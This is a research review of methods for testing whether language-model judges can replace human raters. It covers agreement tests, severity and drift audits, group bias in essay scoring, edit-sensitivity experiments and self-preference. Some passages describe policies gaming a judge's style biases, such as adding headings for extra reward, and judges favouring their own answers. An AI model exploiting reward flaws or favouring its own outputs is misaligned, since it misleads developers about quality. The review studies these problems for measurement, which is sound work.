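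Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew the right answers and could make the machine more or less accurate than the humans. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the machines that were better than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the better machines. At the same false acceptance rate, it accepted more of the better machines than either earlier test did.

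The study then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed, or 35%. When each model could use its best prompt, 95 passed, or 47%. The higher figure somewhat overstates the models' performance, because a borderline judge got up to five attempts. But 11 of the 18 models were small open ones, which probably lowered both figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

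The result depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed the test on restaurant-review sentiment, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was .90 and the best mixed panel reached .61. In 49 of the 71 passes, the machine's label raised the panel's agreement, so it fitted the panel better than a typical rater's label did.

One dataset, of small photographs of objects and animals, had known answers to check the test against. The average human rater was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is the best evidence that the test selects good raters, but it comes from a task where human raters rarely make the same mistakes.

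Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least .2, which they call fair agreement, because the margin grows as the humans disagree more. In a panel of three, a random labeller makes two of the three comparisons between raters random, so alpha falls by about two thirds. If the human alpha is .30, it falls by .20 against a margin of .07, and the random labeller fails. If the human alpha is .10, it falls by .07 against a margin of .09, and the random labeller passes. In the simulations, random labels started to pass once human alpha dropped below .1.

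This condition excludes much of the data that resembles alignment training. Alpha among human raters was .12 for preferences between generated images, .04 for generated videos and .01 for synthetic speech. It was .28 for MultiPref, a collection of preferences between chatbot answers. Replacing a human rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the MultiPref figure to .33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to .24.

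### Contested items

Some studies have found that machine judges do especially well, compared with people, on the items that people dispute. The panel of three shows why we should be suspicious of this result. A pair counts as contested only if one rater differs from the other two, so any two raters agree, on average, on only a third of the panel's 40 contested pairs. The machine agrees with an individual rater on 58% of the same pairs, which is well above the human rate but only 8 points above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

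*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect in three published collections of ratings from software engineering. One contains commit messages, the short notes programmers write to explain a change to a program. Six people had rated how well each message gave the reason for the change, and they disagreed by two points or more on half of the messages. On those messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of .63 with the raters' median, while the raters had an alpha of .40 with each other.

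The researchers then held out each rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the other five. This matched human baseline was .57, so GPT-4's lead shrank from .24 to .06, a difference that could easily be chance. When three raters determined which messages were contested and the other three supplied the scores, the lead was .03.

On summaries of computer code, matching the baseline didn't remove GPT-4-turbo's lead. Each summary had three raters, and on the contested ones GPT-4-turbo still led the held-out humans by .43 when judging whether the content was adequate. The researchers then put a human in the machine's place by holding out one rater and counting a summary as contested if the other two disagreed. The held-out rater led by .48 on summaries of Java code and .39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, led by only .26 and .30.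 An ordinary rater thus gets a bigger "superhuman" lead than the machine simply because that rater's scores weren't used to choose the summaries.

In all nine comparisons, which included both contested and uncontested items, the machine judges that the original studies had rated best agreed with individual human raters less than the raters agreed with each other. Chance could explain the gap only for code readability. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and all three scored significantly below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons.

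This seems to conflict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16 passes out of 20 on AltRA-Test. Part of the difference comes from the rule for passing, since a machine can be measurably worse than a person and still fall within a non-inferiority margin. The prompts may also contribute. He, Shan and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts word for word, though those studies had chosen them for older models, while Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result. The tasks also differ, and AltRA-Test's results suggest that this matters a great deal.

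### How many people one judge is worth

A pass means the machine can stand in for one typical rater. Developers who want reliable labels often buy several per item, so they also need to know how the machine compares with a group. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, proposed a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment does as well as the machine's. To find it, a researcher combines the labels of one, two, three or more people, scores each combination against other raters, and compares those scores with the machine's.

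Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a judge against one rater at a time when disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. If 60% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, a judge that always picks the first answer agrees with 60% of people, but it would score nearly 100% against the majority vote of a large panel.

In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a rater equivalence of about two for GPT-5. The task was to rate how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 places in seven chatbot answers. GPT-5's ratings correlated at .66 with the average of 36 participants. For 29 of the 36, GPT-5's ratings tracked the average of the other participants more closely than the person's own ratings did.

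The judge beat 29 of the 36 participants individually but only matched the averaged ratings of two. Both describe the same result, because averaging even two people's ratings removes a lot of individual noise. If a pair of participants correlates at .66 with the group, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies roughly .53 for one participant and .81 for five. A developer who pays five people per item would therefore get ratings that follow the group's a good deal less closely by switching to this judge.

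The developer also could not make up the loss by running more judges. Xu and colleagues found that averaging several model judges helped only modestly, and they suspect that models are less independent of each other than people are. The figure of two also describes a narrow group's taste in advertisements. The participants were recruited in China, all had at least some college education, and they were rating English text.

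*ACORN* (2024), an older study that used human ratings of written explanations, found less value in a machine rater. Adding a language model to one or two human raters brought the combined label slightly closer to the full panel's, with a gain of under .02 in correlation. Even in the best case, the mixed panel did worse than the same number of humans.

### What a pass depends on

All these results depend on who is on the panel. Calderon and colleagues warn that a team could recruit careless raters to make its machine look good, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed. Reporting agreement would expose careless raters but not mistakes the raters share, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that AltRA-Test can't detect errors that the machine has in common with the humans.

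A machine can also pass by matching only the majority's ratings. DICES-350 is a set of chatbot conversations that people of different ages, education levels, genders and races rated for safety. Four models passed AltRA-Test on the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. Running 13 tests gives even a good model more chances to fail through bad luck, so the result doesn't prove that the three models misjudge what Latinx raters find unsafe. Still, a pass on the whole pool isn't enough to show that a model can replace raters in every group.

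The ε in the Alternative Annotator Test reflects what raters cost, and Omar and colleagues chose a margin of 0.1 because it separated good simulated raters from bad ones. Neither margin is justified by measurements of how much label error a reward model can tolerate before the policy gets worse, which would require training experiments.

Like a plain agreement rate, these tests don't account for which items the machine gets wrong. In the panel of three, the machine disagreed with a unanimous human verdict on 12 pairs. Even if the better answer were the shorter one in all 12, the AltRA-Test result and every p-value in the table would stay the same.

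This problem is worse when the machine provides live reward, because the 5% limit on false passes applies only to items from the same source as the test sample, and the policy's answers change as it trains. If the answers get longer, for example, a rare kind of pair that the machine often misjudges can become common. The developer would have to collect new human labels on the latest answers and rerun the test, probably several times before training ends.

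## Audits of severity, halo, drift and group differences

A replacement test gives a pass or a fail, but it doesn't show how a machine judge's ratings are skewed. A judge that scores every answer a point too low needs a different remedy from one that does so only for answers in a particular dialect. Exam boards audit human raters for such errors, and the same methods work on machine judges.

Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other raters, and leniency is the opposite. Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate qualities. Central tendency is avoiding both ends of the scale. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) point out in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* that this misstates the scores of the best and the weakest writers. Drift is a change in any of these habits over time.

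### Every judge scores every text

Suppose one rater gives essays an average score of 3.2 and another gives 3.8. The first rater may be harsher, or may have received weaker essays. Exam boards can't afford to have every rater read every essay, so they use a statistical model to separate the two explanations. Machine judges are cheap enough that every judge can score every text several times. In this crossed design, differences between the judges' averages come from the judges, not the texts.

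*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this design with 12 language models from four providers and 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from four questions in the 2012 ASAP contest. Each model scored each essay three times from a written rubric, and the model calls cost about $460 in total. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

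Researchers read such a grid of scores with two models. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each judge's severity:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P(k) is the probability that a judge gives a text the score k. θ is the quality of the text, α is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of the competency, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. These four parameters are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. If one judge is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, a judge one logit harsher who is choosing between those two scores will give the 4 27% of the time.

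The basic model gives each judge a single severity for all texts. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic, and that standard models also ignore the order in which a rater reads texts. An analyst can test the single-severity assumption by adding a term for each combination of judge and kind of text.

The other model, generalizability theory, splits the variance of the scores by source. These are the shares for the ENEM essays:

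| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Topic | 3.5% |
| Essay, within its topic | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 7.8% |

"Judge × essay" is how much a judge favours or marks down a particular essay, after accounting for the judge's usual severity. The essay share includes everything the judges agree on, including any mistakes they all make.

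Calculating these shares requires more than one judge or prompt. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. About 5% of the judge's verdicts were wrong, yet a standard reliability coefficient was almost the same for its verdicts (.5223) as for the known correct verdicts (.5231). The coefficient mostly reflected differences among the answers. Without a second judge or prompt, learning about the judge requires known answers.

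### Severity and versions

On the ENEM essays, all 12 judges had correlations with the human marks between .47 and .56, so a developer choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between them. But Llama 3.3 70B (correlation .50) averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (.53) averaged 189 below, a difference of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

The human marks came from practice websites that published one set of marks per essay and no information about the markers. They are a weak basis for deciding which judge has the right standard, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on them.

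The ASAP essays allow a comparison with trained raters. The two raters' average marks differed by at most 1% of the score range on each question, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' were 8 to 15 times larger. That ratio may still be too high. If several people shared the role of "rater 1", as is common in large exams, differences in their severity would have partly averaged out. The judges also had only a rubric to work from. Marked examples reduced the models' errors on the physics essays and would probably have narrowed the spread here too.

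Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from lenient to severe (a rank correlation of .89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably (.56).

Severity changed between model versions in all five comparisons. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They fell by 19 from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite, and fell by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4. Developers therefore can't assume that upgrades will consistently make a judge stricter or more lenient. They also can't always keep using the old version, since Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

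Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity would shift while agreement with the human marks stayed the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but chance could explain every swap. The test could detect only differences above about .11 in QWK, so smaller effects remain possible.

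### Repetition and halo

Many developers run a judge several times and average the results. In generalizability theory, the consistency of an average over k runs is

φ(k) = Var(essay) / (Var(essay) + Var(repetition) / k)

With the shares in the table, the formula gives .88 for one run and .96 for three. It leaves out the judge's severity and its tendency to score particular essays too high or too low, so a score can be almost perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. Nine of the judges reached .80 with one run, and the other three needed two. Yet the best judge came closer to the human scores than a second trained rater did on only one of the four ASAP questions. On question 7, its root-mean-square error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two human raters.

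The findings on halo are less settled, because machine judges showed more halo than human raters in one comparison and less in another. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's errors on different competencies, after removing the effects of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. The correlation averaged .26 for the judges on the ENEM essays and .15 for human raters on two ASAP questions, which narrowly met the pre-registered criterion for greater halo in machines. But the judges and the human raters had scored different essays in different languages. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same ASAP essays on the same traits, their median halo was .19 and .37 on the two questions, while the human raters' values were .36 and .47 on one and .53 and .59 on the other.

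The later comparison is better matched, but Sunkavalli ran it only after seeing the first result, and the human values rose sharply when the judges were included in the calculation. The study therefore gives no good reason to think machines have more halo than trained people. Asking for each competency score in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, which is useful to a developer who wants distinct scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

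### What anchor essays repair

The judge scores a set of anchor essays that people have already scored. The average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores estimates the judge's severity, and the developer subtracts this gap from all the judge's other scores.

Without anchors, the judges' error on ENEM essays averaged 191 points. Ten anchors reduced it to 167, and a hundred reduced it to 160. Allowing the correction to rescale the scores as well as shift them brought the error down to 154. Much of the remaining error comes from judges disagreeing with the human marks on particular essays, and some comes from errors in the human marks.

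The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though their human marks were passes. After correction with a hundred anchors, this share fell to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

Anchors worked best on version changes. Fresh anchoring for each version reduced the 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing. Rescoring 20 essays under both versions reliably detected four of the five shifts, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays.

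A single offset can't correct severity that changes with essay quality. The judges averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of ENEM essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Part of this is a statistical artefact, since the essays with the highest human marks include many whose marks were raised by chance. To check for this, Sunkavalli sorted ASAP essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two questions, but they didn't on the third and they stretched it on the fourth.

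### Group differences in essay scoring

Severity can also vary with who wrote the text. The best-documented case is the GRE, where ETS compared e-rater with human raters group by group. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) summarise their 2012 study, which found nearly identical averages for most groups but much higher machine scores for test-takers from mainland China. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, reports that on the essay that argues a position, e-rater gave the Chinese test-takers an average of 3.74 out of 6, against 3.29 from human raters. The gap was 0.60 standard deviations, four times the 0.15 limit that essay-scoring programmes apply to the average across all test-takers. On the essay that critiques an argument, African American test-takers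 averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters, a gap of up to 0.18 standard deviations.

Bridgeman and his colleagues suspected that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long, grammatical passages, which e-rater couldn't recognise as off-topic. The gap was smaller on the critique, where memorised text is harder to use. Perelman suggests instead that the cause is how e-rater detects grammatical errors. The classroom version caught only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors, which could favour Mandarin speakers. It was much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, which could penalise African American writers.

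Results from Taiwan count against Perelman's explanation of the Chinese gap. Mandarin is widely spoken there too, but in later GRE data, e-rater scored Taiwanese position essays slightly lower than people did. Coaching in mainland China isn't a complete explanation either, because e-rater also inflated the scores of students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English test for foreign students, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

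In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, ETS researchers Ramineni and Williamson (2018) found another likely cause in how e-rater combines its measures into a score. The Chinese position essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but scored higher on e-rater's measures of organisation and vocabulary. E-rater uses a weighted sum, so length can compensate for errors. Human raters seemed to use conditional rules, which might, for example, cap the score of any essay whose errors obscure its meaning, however long it is. Expert raters who reviewed the most extreme cases concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly and gave length too much weight. Their conclusion is also a human judgment, though, and a gap between groups doesn't by itself show whether the human or the machine scores are biased.

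Language models haven't removed these gaps. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found that a traditional scoring program and language models both differed from human raters on essays by English learners. The traditional program had larger overall gaps than the language models, whose gaps were subtler. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS study in which a ChatGPT grader was biased against Asian Americans. This isn't simply e-rater's bias reversed, because Asian Americans and foreign test-takers are different populations, but a developer can't assume that a new judge will have the same gaps as the old one.

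The subject of a text can affect its rating, as can its author. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate social media comments on a hate-speech scale calibrated with human ratings. All nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. Their severity also shifted significantly with the group a comment targeted in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its general severity would predict, and the models were generally less ready to rate comments about gay people as hateful.

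### What cancels in a comparison

Comparing two answers removes some of these effects. Write a judge's score for answer A as

s(A) = q(A) − α − β(A)

where q(A) is the quality of the answer, α is the judge's overall severity, and β(A) is any extra severity towards A's style or subject. If the same judge compares A with B, the gap is

s(A) − s(B) = q(A) − q(B) − (β(A) − β(B))

The overall severity α cancels out. If a judge compares answers by the same standard it uses to score them, Sonnet 4.6's harshness would not affect its preference labels. Compressing the scale brings the scores closer together, so random errors matter more, but it doesn't by itself rank the worse answer higher.

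The extra severity β cancels only if it is the same for both answers. Suppose a judge is half a logit harsher on answers in a certain dialect. If two answers are equally good and only one uses the dialect, the judge will choose the other 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels will learn the penalty. A penalty for the topic of the prompt usually cancels because both answers share the topic, but it doesn't cancel if only one answer mentions the sensitive subject, such as Muslims.

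Anchors can't correct this in preference labels, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves every comparison unchanged. For essay grades, that subtraction is the most helpful correction.

The variance shares from the ENEM essays give a rough idea of what remains when one judge compares two essays on the same topic. The topic, judge and judge × topic shares cancel, while the essay, judge × essay and repetition shares remain. If scores follow a normal distribution, two judges from the panel would put a random pair of essays in the same order about 76% of the time. Unlimited repetition would raise this only to 79%, because it wouldn't remove each judge's tendency to score particular essays higher or lower.

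*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such leanings are partly stable preferences. In the study, 21 judges chose between answers in 50,013 pairs and compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute. The weights differed considerably between judges but were very similar when estimated from different halves of the same judge's data. One judge, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change which attributes the reward model learns to reward.

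Adjusting these weights can also correct a judge's overall comparisons. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights from reference labels, some from people and some from other sources. Average agreement with reference labels on new pairs rose from 66% to 72%. But the method depends on the attribute comparisons being right, and judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

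A bias for the first answer shown doesn't cancel either, because only one answer can come first. Two of the 21 judges had such severe order bias in their attribute comparisons that Cao and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. Suppose A is one logit better than B and the judge gives the first answer a bonus of one logit. A wins 88% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. Showing each pair in both orders gives an average of 69%, close to the 73% of an unbiased judge. Random ordering has the same effect over many pairs, with more noise in each label. But if one model's answers always come first, the bonus will favor that model in every comparison.

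### Absolute scores as rewards

Some developers skip comparisons and use a judge's scores directly as rewards. Constant severity may still cancel out, because several training algorithms generate a group of answers to one prompt and reward each answer for how far its score exceeds the group's average. Taking a point off every score then leaves the rewards unchanged. Compressing the scores does affect training, because halving all the gaps between rewards is equivalent to doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

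Severity matters again when a developer applies a fixed cut-off, such as keeping only answers that score at least 8 out of 10, or mixes scores from different judges. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model scored by a lenient judge can outrank one scored by a strict judge for that reason alone. On the ENEM figures, if Llama 3.3 scored one essay and Sonnet 4.6 scored another on the same topic, the essay scored by Llama would get the higher score about 87% of the time, regardless of which essay was better. Changing the judge's version partway through training can cause the same problem if the developer compares new scores with stored ones. Anchors help in all these cases.

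They don't help when a judge's severity depends on style. ETS found that e-rater scored AI-written essays higher than human raters did, because polished language raised the score even when the ideas were limited. In training, if a judge scores answers with headings half a point too high, the policy can gain that half point on every prompt by adding headings.

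## Experiments that change the quality of the text being judged

Headings, polished language and length can raise a score because they usually accompany better work in the texts that people have marked. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, note that a program that looked only at essay length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, even though such a program is clearly not valid. An agreement study can't reveal this flaw when the good essays are also the long ones, but an experiment can reveal it by changing the quality of a text while keeping its length and style the same.

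### What e-rater counts

Version 2 of e-rater replaced more than 60 features with ten:

| Feature | What e-rater measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Faults of each kind per word, on a logarithmic scale |
| Organisation | How many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay it can find |
| Development | The average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are |
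| Word length | The average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's essays use the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those of top essays |

E-rater puts the features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and adjusts the result to match the average and spread of a human rater's scores. The weights can come from a regression that best predicts human scores, or experts can set them. Ben-Simon and Bennett warn that the choices that best predict one group of raters' scores may make little sense to writing educators. Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights did about as well as weights fitted separately to each exam, so experts could set sensible weights with little loss in performance. In the fitted versions, organisation and development had the most weight, and topic vocabulary had about 15%. But no set of weights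 can make up for a missing feature, and none of the ten features measures whether a claim is true or whether the reasons support it.

By the usual standards, e-rater did very well. On nine of ten groups of essays, it agreed with a human rater at least as well as another human rater did. From two essays by each of almost 2,000 students, Attali and Burstein also estimated a nearly perfect correlation between the human and e-rater true scores. As with Page's program, though, ranking students in nearly the same order as people do doesn't show that e-rater measures the same qualities.

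### Perelman on length, Deane on fluency

E-rater's designers tried to keep its features independent of length, but length affects several of them. To handle essays with no errors, e-rater adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. An error-free essay of 400 words therefore gets half the error rate of an error-free essay of 200. Perelman reports in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that two ETS researchers later found organisation and development so closely tied to length that a word count could replace both. In *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) describe one study in which length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater's scores.

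Human raters reward length too. In data Perelman collected, length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He concludes that length matters mostly when people write in a hurry about something they haven't thought about. Part of the drop may also be because longer assignments often set a word range, which leaves less variation in length to explain scores. Either way, a scorer that relies on length would do much worse on the longer assignments.

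*On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views* (Deane, 2013) defended features like those e-rater uses. As Perelman summarises the argument, they measure vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, which are real parts of writing skill. A student who struggles with vocabulary and spelling has less attention left for the argument and the reader, so a long, accurate essay is some evidence that the student could attend to both. But according to Barkaoui and Woodworth, Deane accepted that machine scoring couldn't measure the quality of an argument or whether the content was meaningful.

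Perelman replies that much of the research behind this argument studied schoolchildren who wrote for 12 or 15 minutes, and that keyboards and spell checkers have since changed how people write. AI has changed it far more. ETS now warns that surface features may reveal less about the reasoning in a text, because AI can improve them with little effort. Deane's argument hardly applies to chatbot answers. A language model writes fluent, correctly spelled prose whether or not its reasoning is sound, so fluency is almost no evidence about the rest of the answer.

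### Edits in both directions

In 2006 McGee edited essays to see what machine scorers would miss. Barkaoui and Woodworth report that reordering the sentences, or changing whether the statements were true, left the scores unchanged. Many later experiments on language-model judges instead changed something irrelevant, such as the layout, and checked whether the verdict stayed the same.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge has to pass both kinds of test, and they define a measure for each:

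S (invariance) = share of quality-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged

R (sensitivity) = share of quality-changing edits that change the verdict

A judge that gives every text a 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible, so evidence that judges ignore formatting cannot show that they notice real changes. Averaging S and R doesn't help, because both of these useless judges would score 0.5.

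The cut-off a developer uses to turn grades into verdicts affects both measures. With a cut-off that lets a judge catch more real changes, the judge will usually also react to more harmless ones. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade, set the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

The quality being judged was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model made small edits to claims, and a model from a different family checked that nothing else had changed. Three people then decided whether one version claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which version was the edit. People made the final decision because a model might overlook the same things as the judges. Any two of the three people agreed 85% of the time on average, and the majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to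 inflate a claim. Seven judges from other model families graded the claims, which covered four domains.

Average invariance was 0.945, partly because the researchers chose cut-offs that made it high. The main finding is that average sensitivity at those cut-offs was 0.319, meaning the judges' verdicts did not reflect about two thirds of the changes that people had recognised. The verdicts still changed about six times as often after these edits as after harmless ones. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or low-cost models, so the best current models may well do better.

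The invariance figure doesn't cover length. The study dropped both kinds of edit that were meant to lengthen a sentence harmlessly, because the three people disagreed about whether they were harmless. Some of the early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. After a filter removed these, one of the three still thought that describing something more precisely changed the sentence's claim.

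*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of edit a few months before Chen and colleagues, who believed that earlier work on judges had tested only invariance. It also cites a 2024 study in which judges often missed deliberate damage to an answer. One of its tests used 16 records of AI agents at work, edited so that the agent broke a rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each got 14 right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 11. These are few cases, but the rates are far above 0.319, probably because a broken rule is easier to spot than a slightly inflated claim. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without a description of the edits. The same judges often did worst when only spacing or indentation had changed, though each test used only about ten texts.

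### Broader claims and stronger claims

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to inflate a claim such as "this drug may relieve pain in adults". Changing "adults" to "people of all ages" widens its scope, while deleting "may" increases its strength. On average, the judges noticed 38% of the scope edits and 26% of the strength edits:

| Edit | Classed as | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | .445 |
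| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | .445 |
| Condition removed | Strength | .379 |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | Scope | .358 |
| Wider population | Scope | .299 |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strength | .235 |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Strength | .210 |

All seven judges detected scope edits more often than the other edits, although for one judge the difference was only .003. The two groups of edits changed sentence length by about the same amount, so edit size doesn't explain the result.

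Condition removal doesn't fit the pattern well. Deleting "in adults with healthy kidneys" makes a claim sound more certain but also extends it to more people. Counting it as a scope edit widens the average gap between the groups from .12 to about .16. The judges seem to notice changes in what a claim covers better than changes in how certain it sounds. Chen and colleagues also write in their abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when someone asks a model to be accurate, but they hadn't run that experiment.

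### Labels that surface features can predict

Agreement studies can overlook this weakness because surface features predict many of the labels they use. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested them on five public label sets. Their summary figure of 55% to 67% of labels recovered covers only the four sets of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, and surface features predicted its ratings poorly.

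Surface features correctly predict 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, and GPT-4 matched about 80% of those votes. A judge could reach 80% agreement by matching the human vote on every pair that surface features predict correctly and on only 39% of the others. A researcher could check for this by reporting the judge's agreement separately for the pairs that surface features predict incorrectly.

Simple predictors get more than halfway from 50% to 80% agreement, so 80% agreement is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. The human votes may still be good, since a longer answer may contain more useful material. The MT-Bench answers also came from models of very different strengths, so style may partly reveal which model was better.

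Attempts to control for length can also overcorrect. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was designed to keep longer answers from having an advantage. But the preferred answer is the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a reward model that favours short answers will score above chance. RM-Bench has a better design, in which each pair of answers appears at three levels of style. The surface predictors got only 54.7% of its labels right.

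### Length bias and self-preference

Recent judges seem to have less length bias than human labels. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that found a negligible bias towards wordy answers. In their own data, longer sentences got only slightly better grades, with correlations between .03 and .11. On essays, Mathew and colleagues found that language models scored short ones higher than people did. Replacing human labels with machine labels might therefore reduce a reward model's bias towards long answers. To test this, a developer could give human raters and the judge the same padded answers, after making sure that the padding adds nothing of value.

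A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies that try to separate this preference from real differences in quality. A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

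*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes another approach, keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names didn't help, and the bias was about 8% smaller when the judges could see them. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

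Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result when models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Blind self-preference may therefore depend on something in the written answers, such as style or content. Length and familiar wording don't seem to be the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some self-preference remained among outputs whose wording was most predictable to the judge, and that it was stronger for outputs the judge recognised as its own.

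Shared mistakes are another likely cause. A model that has learned a wrong dose will write it in an answer and approve it when judging, while a better-informed judge will mark it down. If one model writes and judges both answers in a pair, its general preference for its own work cancels out, but its approval of the wrong dose doesn't.

### An example with a missing warning

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache, and a developer prepares four answers:

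- **Original:** "Yes, most adults can, unless they have had a stomach ulcer."
- **Reworded:** "Most adults can, yes, but not if they've had a stomach ulcer."
- **Warning removed:** "Yes, most adults can."
- **Warning replaced:** "Yes, most adults can, and many people find that it helps."

A good judge should rate the original and the reworded answer about equally and prefer both to the last two. The reworded answer shows whether a judge marks down any change from the original. The last answer is about as long as the original, so it shows whether a judge marks down the third only for being shorter.

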